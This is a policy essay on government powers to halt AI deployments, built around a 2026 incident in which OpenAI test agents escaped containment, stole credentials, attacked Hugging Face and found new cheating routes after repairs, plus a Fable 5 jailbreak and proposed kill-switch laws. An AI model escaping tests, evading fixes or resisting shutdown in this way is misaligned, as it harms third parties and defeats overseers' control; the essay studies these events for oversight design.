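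The agents did little to resist after Hugging Face locked them out. In METR's examples, some noticed that their stolen keys had stopped working and decided to wait, while another told the message board that the route had closed. But a repair can fail even if the agents aren't trying to defeat it. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service on 6 July and closed the known routes out, agents still looking for a way to cheat found a new one within two days. This is a reason to have somebody test a repair before the model runs again.

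### Is there an off switch?

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on computers it controlled, but it still took days to find everything. All work with the internal model's family had reportedly stopped by 23 July. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more version it had since found. A halt order for a hosted model should probably require a list of every copy, because a developer can switch off its public service and still have the model running elsewhere.

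Nobody can switch off a virus, or an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. On 16 July Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the model that had attacked it was open-weight. It had already closed the flaw, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers, which it could do in either case. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to cut the agents off from a customer's server that they were using as a base. Like public health measures, these steps protect the people exposed and slow the spread without removing the source. Responders may not know for days what kind of model they are facing, so the plan for the first hours can't depend on switching it off.

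A halt order on an open-weight model could still reach a known operator, a cloud company that rents out the computers, or a website that distributes the parameters, but not someone running a private copy on their own machines.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own servers, The Stack reported. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A halt order that covered the wrong model could therefore deprive defenders of their tools, so officials would need a quick way to grant exemptions.

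### When the developer is abroad

During the pandemic, each government could at least test and isolate people on its own territory, whatever its neighbours did. In the July 2026 attack, both the model's developer and the victim were American companies. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis".

Most governments would be in that position whether the model was American or Chinese, because a handful of companies in those two countries develop the most advanced ones. If foreign agents attacked British hospitals, British officials could block connections, give orders to companies in Britain and call the US or Chinese government, but they couldn't stop the agents at the source. A power to take models off the British market also wouldn't have covered OpenAI's internal model, which was never on any market. For these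 countries, a named contact at each foreign developer and an agreement with its government may save more time than a strong domestic halt power.

### The developer as first responder

Companies took all the measures that stopped the agents in July, and no government had to order them to. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but it had already locked the agents out when it announced that it had done so.

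Developers then went further than the incident required. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within days said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A regulator without staff already inside the company could hardly have acted as fast.

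The same record can support the opposite conclusion, that a company able to stop within hours may have little reason to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June responders knew that agents were misusing an internal service but let the test continue. Testing resumed on 7 July, two days after OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over that service. The alert that finally stopped the test came from an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, after three days of attack on another company had set off no alarm at OpenAI. OpenAI would have lost research time by stopping, while most of the damage from continuing fell on Hugging Face.

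Ignorance explains part of this. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand in early July what the message board meant. But incentives partly explain that ignorance, because a company decides what to monitor. The pauses of August and September don't settle the question, since they came after the July attack had become public, and OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how long to pause.

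There is therefore better evidence of developers' ability to stop quickly than of their willingness to do so, though it comes mostly from one company in one summer. It makes sense for the developer to stop first, with its staff authorised in writing to act. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that security officers who reviewed the attack recommend giving named people authority in advance to shut agents down. Government would help most when the developer hesitates to stop and when it later wants to restart.

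### The 2020 debate

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, AI safety researchers argued about what it implied for their field. Victoria Krakovna opened the discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for such research. Many of her colleagues expected that if AI advanced gradually, people would have time to learn from smaller failures, heed warnings and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna replied that institutions had all three advantages with COVID-19 and that most wasted them. Unless institutions improved, she wasn't sure that gradual progress would be much safer than a sudden leap.

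Rohin Shah, another researcher, pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. He thought this was too slow for a virus but more than fast enough for AI if the dangers emerged over several years. He also expected the underlying causes of AI failures to stay much the same as systems improved, so people could learn from failures in weaker systems. Yet he conceded that AI might never produce a distinct crisis that would make institutions hurry, and said he would be pessimistic if safety depended on noticing failures in powerful systems and then mobilising quickly. Another participant worried that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct the response.

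The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both Shah and Krakovna. OpenAI staff saw agents breaking the rules in late May, and the company stopped the test 54 days later, on 19 July, which is close to Shah's two months. He was also right that the early failures would resemble the later one, since agents were already using message boards and forbidden internet access in May. Krakovna was right that people would see the warnings and carry on. One of METR's investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

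If OpenAI had treated the behaviour in May as the start of the emergency, it would have had two months to respond, which was plenty. Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, it had only a weekend. An AI safety body that waits for visible harm before using its emergency procedures would also have too little time, so at least some of its triggers should be warning signs, such as an agent repeatedly getting out of a test environment.

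## What happened when governments halted AI models under laws written for other purposes?

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut foreigners off from its two newest models. Within five hours, no customer anywhere could use them. Italy's data protection authority had taken a similar step against OpenAI's ChatGPT in March 2023. Neither government had a law for halting a dangerous AI system. The US used export controls, which exist to keep weapons and sensitive technology from adversaries, and Italy used privacy law.

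### The American order, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) to block hacking. US officials and the UK AI Security Institute helped test these safeguards before the launch.

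Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

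On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the problem was minor. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that White House officials later said they had spent hours asking the company to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning had come unexpectedly, with a 90-minute deadline.

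The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to a copy seen by News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

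Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but on Tuesday 16 June the talks reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick let selected "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

Officials issued a binding order little more than a day after Jassy's call, perhaps because they already had the measure in mind. They had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, in a dispute about which foreign companies could use Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The National Security Agency had also been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

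### How good was the evidence?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, set out the government's case on the Saturday. He said that a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He also said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon, and that a company known for putting safety first had put a consumer product ahead of safety. This case is stronger than many critics allowed. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so a report that users could bypass the safeguards was a reason to worry, and officials asked for a voluntary fix before giving an order.

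Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. It gave no facts to support this. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The jailbreak doesn't explain this, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with, so officials could learn little about it from a way around Fable's safeguards.

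Anthropic disputed the importance of the jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were few, minor and already known. After having Amazon's full report for two weeks, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code, and several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

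If that is right, the order kept nothing from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake, but it has some outside support. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On balance, the jailbreak was probably a false alarm. The suspicion about China is harder to judge because the public case for it rests mostly on unnamed sources.

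Testers might have been able to repeat Amazon's prompts on a few older models in an afternoon, which would have shown officials whether Fable 5 added to the danger. It isn't clear that anyone in government did this first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. That left open whether CAISI had checked the report before Lutnick signed. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

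Acting first and checking afterwards can be reasonable, as with OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its internal tests. But Anthropic says Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, and the letter set no deadline for officials to re-examine the evidence.

### Export law as an off switch

Officials could act this quickly because they had a form of standing authority under export law. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter "informing" it that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

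It is doubtful whether those laws cover the use of an AI model. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But somebody who uses Fable 5 gets answers to their questions and never receives the model's weights. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

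Lawyers disagreed about how far officials could extend export-control law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's advice on carrying out a cyberattack might count as such information. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, objected that the letter restricted the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers would help anyone develop. It also noted that the rule on military intelligence applies only to listed countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

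Using export law also determined whom the order affected. Export law sorts people by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans would have kept their access and the danger Sacks described would have remained. Because it couldn't, the order cut off everyone, including organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect American infrastructure. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on the weights could even keep some of Anthropic's researchers away from the model they were supposed to repair.

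Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by training a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. That took up to two and a half weeks, so an instruction to fix the jailbreak within 90 minutes could in practice be met only by withdrawing the model. Anthropic might have been able to send all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 in the meantime. That would have annoyed programmers, and the filters might have missed some requests, but most users would have kept Fable 5. A power designed for AI could let officials order such a partial measure.

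### Terms for the return

The letter of 12 June gave no conditions for lifting the controls. Six days later, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for those conditions. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide on the model's return.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June set out terms only after the two sides had agreed on them. As quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that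 the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane is not neutral, since it represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued the government on 23 June, alleging that it had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on the order.

The partial return on 26 June was sensible in that it restored the model first to users whom officials could vet. But it also meant that officials were deciding which customers got access. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but a testing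 centre has no particular skill at judging whether a hospital or a bank deserves access, which is a different job from judging whether a model is safe.

People with otherwise opposing views criticized the order. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asked whether the government would now switch off a model every time someone found a flaw. A supporter of AI oversight wrote in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the order had not improved safety at all. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who found it "baffling" that the government was loosening controls on chips for China while cutting its allies off from a tool for securing their systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country relying on foreign technology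 can be "unplugged overnight". Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei, whose warnings he considered fearmongering. Others suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in court against the administration.

The order may also make developers less willing to volunteer their models for testing. Ten days before it, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to use against those that didn't follow the framework. But Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5 and says they explicitly approved the release, though officials told Axios that the company had failed to honour the executive order. Other developers have less reason to take part in testing if they can get what they believe is approval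 and still have their model halted three days after launch.

### Italy and ChatGPT

In Italy the law fitted the complaint better. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed information about users' conversations and subscribers' payments. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an inquiry, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so this worked as a halt order. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate.

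The authority's president signed the order alone. Its rules already allowed this when a matter was too urgent to wait for the board, but the order would lapse unless the board ratified it at its next meeting, which had to take place within thirty days. The authority published its reasons the day after the order, including that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on people's personal data and did not check users' ages. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer whose message Benedetto (2023) quoted in a mailing-list reply, complained that the order did not explain why the matter couldn't wait for the board.

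On 11 April the board set out its conditions for ChatGPT's return in Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them. The conditions covered the same matters as the complaints, including the privacy notice and age checks, and also required a public information campaign. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

The inquiry went on for another year and a half, and in November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, as ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. It held that Italy had no legal power to decide the case and did not rule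 on whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Under EU privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base usually leads cross-border cases.

The judgment concerned the fine and came almost three years after the emergency order ended. It still matters for emergency planning because a regulator may have the power to stop a foreign developer's service for a month but turn out to lack the power to decide whether the developer did anything wrong.

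### The two orders compared

| | United States, June 2026 | Italy, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the order | One day after Amazon's chief executive alerted officials; models off within five hours | Ten days after the data leak; immediate effect |
| Precision | Aimed at foreigners; stopped everyone | Aimed at users in Italy; stopped only them |
| Reasons given | Legal grounds without supporting facts, in a private letter | Published the next day, though not the reason for the urgency |
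| Route of appeal | None in the letter; a customer sued, then dropped the case | The courts, where OpenAI later challenged the fine |
| Conditions for return | None in advance | In writing after 12 days |
| Time to restoration | 14 days for selected organisations, 19 for the public | 29 days |

The Italian order looks better on almost every row except those for speed, including speed of restoration. Written conditions evidently don't guarantee a quick return. Anthropic and American officials met almost daily, and both wanted to end the dispute. The government wanted this partly because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American industry. Written conditions would be more useful to a company that officials are in no hurry to help, since it could show a court or the public that it had met them.

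Italy also had the easier task. Its authority's complaint was about privacy, so the order only had to cover users in Italy, whom an online service can identify fairly well from their internet addresses. If the concern had been cyberattacks, an order protecting Italians' data would have done little, because attackers in other countries could have kept using the model against Italian targets.

Both companies ran their models on servers they controlled, and both obeyed, though Anthropic publicly disputed the order. A government can already stop such a company's model within hours, even under a law written for another purpose. A faster order would have made little difference in June 2026, because carrying it out took under five hours, while sorting out the evidence and the terms for restoring the model took more than two weeks. It is still unknown how a government would fare against a developer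 that refused or that kept its servers abroad.

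## What should a standing power to halt a deployment contain?

British officials drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic after a national exercise in 2016. When the coronavirus arrived, they already had much of the emergency law they needed, and they adapted it. Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons took it through every stage in one day, without a vote, and it became law on 25 March.

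MPs therefore had a single sitting to question more than 300 pages. One part of the Act let police take potentially infectious people away for testing. The Crown Prosecution Service checked the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong, because there was no evidence that the people charged were potentially infectious. The police were applying a law that was only days old, though a longer debate might not have prevented those mistakes.

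Ministers imposed the lockdown in England on 26 March under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, not the new Act. The 1984 Act was a standing authority that let them make rules first and ask Parliament to approve them afterwards. A prepared draft bill saves drafting time, but it still needs a sitting legislature to pass it. California had this problem with AI in December 2026. The governor's office had draft bills, but the old legislature's term had ended on 30 November. The new one was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

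A standing authority avoids that wait, but lawmakers have to settle the details before they know what the emergency will look like: what must have happened before officials can act, how sure they must be, who decides, what they may order, and how the order ends.

### One law and three proposals

The European Union already has such a power. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, if necessary by examining its source code. The office can do this when it can't tell from documents whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating a "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission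 could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in committee on 26 November and that Lieu hoped for a vote before the Congress ended in early January. The idea may do better in the next Congress, since Democrats had just won both houses and elected Lieu to their House leadership. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the timing uncertain while the president is from the other party.

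In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control. A mid-2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, would only have required them to disclose whether they could, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. In September 2026 Newsom revived the idea of a "kill switch" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). On 18 November he released recommendations that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for the bills (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order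 to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

The British proposal is the furthest from becoming law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems. In May 2026 the amendment had eleven supporters and the government had not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

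| | EU AI Act, Articles 92–93 | US AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Bill in committee | Advice to legislators | Backbench proposal |
| Trigger | Breach of duties, or systemic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control that the developer fails to contain | Catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security |
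| Standard of proof | "Serious and substantiated concern" for systemic risk | The Secretary "determines"; no stated standard | Compelling evidence | The minister judges the risk significant |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | State officials | Secretary of State |
| Measures | Reduce the risk, restrict, withdraw or recall | Anything proportionate, up to shutdown | The least restrictive that suffices | Shut down a data centre or an AI system |
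| During an appeal | Order stands unless an EU court suspends it | Order stands during reconsideration | Order stands unless a court blocks it | High Court challenge, with advance notice if possible |
| Duration | No fixed limit | No expiry | Until the imminent danger has passed | Until the operator has reduced the risk and set up monitoring |
| Verification | Evaluation of the model | Audits, records and inspections | Independent tests beforehand, an investigation afterwards | Regular exercises |

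### What counts as an emergency?

The US bill requires that a covered incident "has occurred", but an incident can qualify without harming anyone. The definition includes cases where an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, conceals a capability, intention or action from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator never intended. Another kind of covered incident does require harm. The system must have done something its developer or operator didn't intend, and that must have killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

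The clause on unintended goals is very broad. If the hospital group's agent started changing medication records without instruction, officials could act at once, because the bill expressly mentions systems that disobey instructions in critical infrastructure. But a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is also pursuing a goal nobody intended. Read literally, the bill would let officials find a covered incident at almost any large developer on almost any day. Only the requirement that an order be proportionate would then restrain them.

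But the bill would leave officials powerless in some serious cases. If a laboratory found that a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, there would be no covered incident, because nothing would have happened yet. The jailbreak behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic probably wouldn't have counted either, unless someone had used it to do damage on the required scale.

California's proposed power to shut down AI models could be used before a catastrophe occurs. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* adds the condition that the developer cannot or will not contain the danger. This condition fits what happened in July, when the companies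 involved could stop the agents faster than any government. But it could delay a shutdown, because officials would have to decide how long to wait before concluding that a developer "will not" act. A statute could set a deadline, for example by giving the developer two hours to contain the system or show that the alarm is false, after which the state could order a shutdown.

The power's scope would also depend heavily on how lawmakers define "catastrophic". California's existing law (California Legislature, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) limits the term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that altered records at one hospital group might not reach that threshold, though the same fault across several thousand customers probably would. The US bill sets a lower threshold for economic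 damage, at $100 million.

The drawback of the European trigger is delay. For a systemic risk, the AI Office has to evaluate the model before the Commission can demand that the developer reduce the risk. Developers also have a right to be heard, normally over at least ten working days. In urgent cases officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards, but the process still seems better suited to a dispute over compliance than to an emergency that starts on a Friday night.

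### Would the US bill have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

The text of Lieu and Moran's bill is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, so the drafters can't have had the attack in mind. The bill might well not have applied to it. OpenAI disclosed the attack two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Agency called the disclosure the bill's immediate catalyst, and it may have hastened the introduction.

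Under the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke out, so Anadolu Agency and Broadband Breakfast doubted that the emergency power would have covered the attack. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI didn't control Hugging Face's servers. But the bill doesn't say that "other structured testing" must take place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably rely on that phrase.

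The drafters had a good reason to exclude some behaviour. Developers provoke their models into misbehaving to find faults, and they would do this less if every success gave officials grounds for a shutdown. Lawmakers could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and end it as soon as the system reaches somebody else's computers.

The bill's definition of a covered company creates another gap. A company is covered if it offers outsiders a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and if it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. The internal model that did most of the attacking had no customers and no revenue. GPT-5.6 Sol did have customers, but OpenAI released it in 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. Read literally, the revenue test exempts every model in the calendar year of its launch,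 when the public knows least about it. A court might treat all of OpenAI's GPT models as one technology. The Secretary could also fix the definition, since the bill orders the department to update it by rule within 90 days and then every year.

The time to order a halt was 27 June, when OpenAI let the test continue despite a security alert. Even under a perfectly drafted law, officials would have had to know about the alert to act on it. The bill gives developers 15 days to report a covered incident, so OpenAI could have waited until 12 July, the day after the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face.

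California's recommendations would at least have covered the internal model, because they apply to training and development as well as release. The containment plans they call for include halting training and disabling autonomous agents. The shutdown power probably wouldn't have applied, though, because OpenAI stopped the test itself within hours of the alert on 19 July and the attack fell well short of the state's current definition of a catastrophe. A result based on those facts is easier to defend than one that depends on whether the agents were being tested.

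### Waiting for an event or acting on a forecast

If officials can halt a deployment only after an event, they will have facts they can show to a court. But the harm may grow while they wait, and for some dangers, acting after the first event could be too late. Letting officials act on a forecast avoids that delay but will cause more false alarms.

How far this is a real dilemma depends on what officials can order. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm it would then do each day, *e* the share of that harm that a measure prevents, and *C* the daily cost of the measure. Taking the measure is better than doing nothing when

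*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

The hospital group's agent can serve as an example again, with invented figures. If the agent is altering records for all its customers, it does $1 billion of harm a day. Shutting the model down prevents all of this harm but costs $50 million a day in cancelled appointments and idle staff. Letting the agent read records but not change them prevents 80 per cent of the harm and costs $2 million a day.

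If officials have only an off switch, they should use it once they think the probability of danger exceeds 5 per cent. If they can also block changes to records, they should do that at 0.25 per cent and shut the model down only above 24 per cent, because the full shutdown costs an extra $48 million and prevents only the remaining fifth of the harm. Officials with a milder measure available would therefore act earlier and shut the model down less often.

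This argument assumes that the milder measure works, which it probably would against a faulty program. But an agent that looks for ways around restrictions, as OpenAI's did, might get past the block. If the block prevented only 30 per cent of the harm, officials should shut the model down at about 7 per cent. Nobody will know these numbers during an emergency, but the reasoning still suggests that a law shouldn't demand the same proof for every measure. A credible report might be enough to restrict one function for a day, while a worldwide shutdown should need much stronger evidence.

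The US bill contains most of the parts of such a scheme. It lists graduated measures: slowing a model down, limiting who can use it, disabling one capability, moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, suspending the model and shutting it down. The bill links these to "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident, so they could be used before any harm occurs. But the list covers technical abilities that developers must maintain, and the Secretary only has to consider it when writing the rules. The separate power to give emergency orders applies only after an incident has occurred. A developer might therefore have to be able to slow its model in response to a credible risk, while officials had no clear power to order this. Congress could fix this by extending the emergency power to credible risks, but only for the mildest measures.

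California's advisers would require officials to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, with a complete shutdown as a last resort. But they seem to want compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe even for the mild measures, which would remove much of the advantage of having them.

### Signing, appealing and ending an order

Under the US bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. Both could help, since the government's AI testers work for the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies may know who is using the model. But the bill doesn't require any tester to examine the evidence. Officials could meet the consultation requirement with a ten-minute call and still not know whether the report that alarmed them was true. It would be safer to require a short written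 assessment from a safety institute, and to allow an order without one if it can't arrive in time.

The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its being issued.

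Keeping the order in force makes sense, because otherwise any developer could delay an emergency measure for a week by filing a form. The rule on silence is less satisfactory. The company gets a definite answer within about seven days instead of possibly waiting months, but officials can refuse without explaining why, which leaves the judges with less to review. The company also has only two days to make its case, when its engineers are probably busy with the incident. Requiring officials to give brief written reasons by the fifth day would add little to their work.

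In California, the order would also take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to block it temporarily. The British amendment would give operators as much notice as possible so that they could go to the High Court. That is fairer than hearing the operator afterwards when there is time, but there might be no time for notice if an agent is copying itself to new servers.

The US bill sets no expiry date for an order, no conditions for lifting it and no duty to review it again after the reconsideration. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, but has no deadline for doing so. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in June, when the order it was under ran "until further notice". California's advisers would have officials withdraw an order once the imminent danger has passed. Under the British amendment, an operator could resume after taking measures to reduce the risk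 and starting to monitor for incidents, so the operator would at least know what to do. A sunset clause would also give the order an expiry date.

### Checking that the model has stopped

A developer that receives an order under the US bill must keep the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check, by audit or inspection if necessary. Investigators will need the weights and records, which a frightened company might otherwise delete. Notifying users gives the hospitals a chance to switch to an older model or to paper.

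The bill doesn't require a list of a model's copies, so inspectors who looked only at the public service could miss a version running elsewhere, as OpenAI itself did at first in July. The department also has 90 days to write the binding rule on shutdown ability but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, so developers might have to build the mechanism before the government has described a good one.

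California's advisers put more weight on checking in advance. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, independent testers would regularly test the containment plans, including by checking whether a model could resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. This is better than discovering problems during an emergency, though a full rehearsal on a model with millions of users would be disruptive. Testers could instead shut the model down for one region or a small group of customers at a time.

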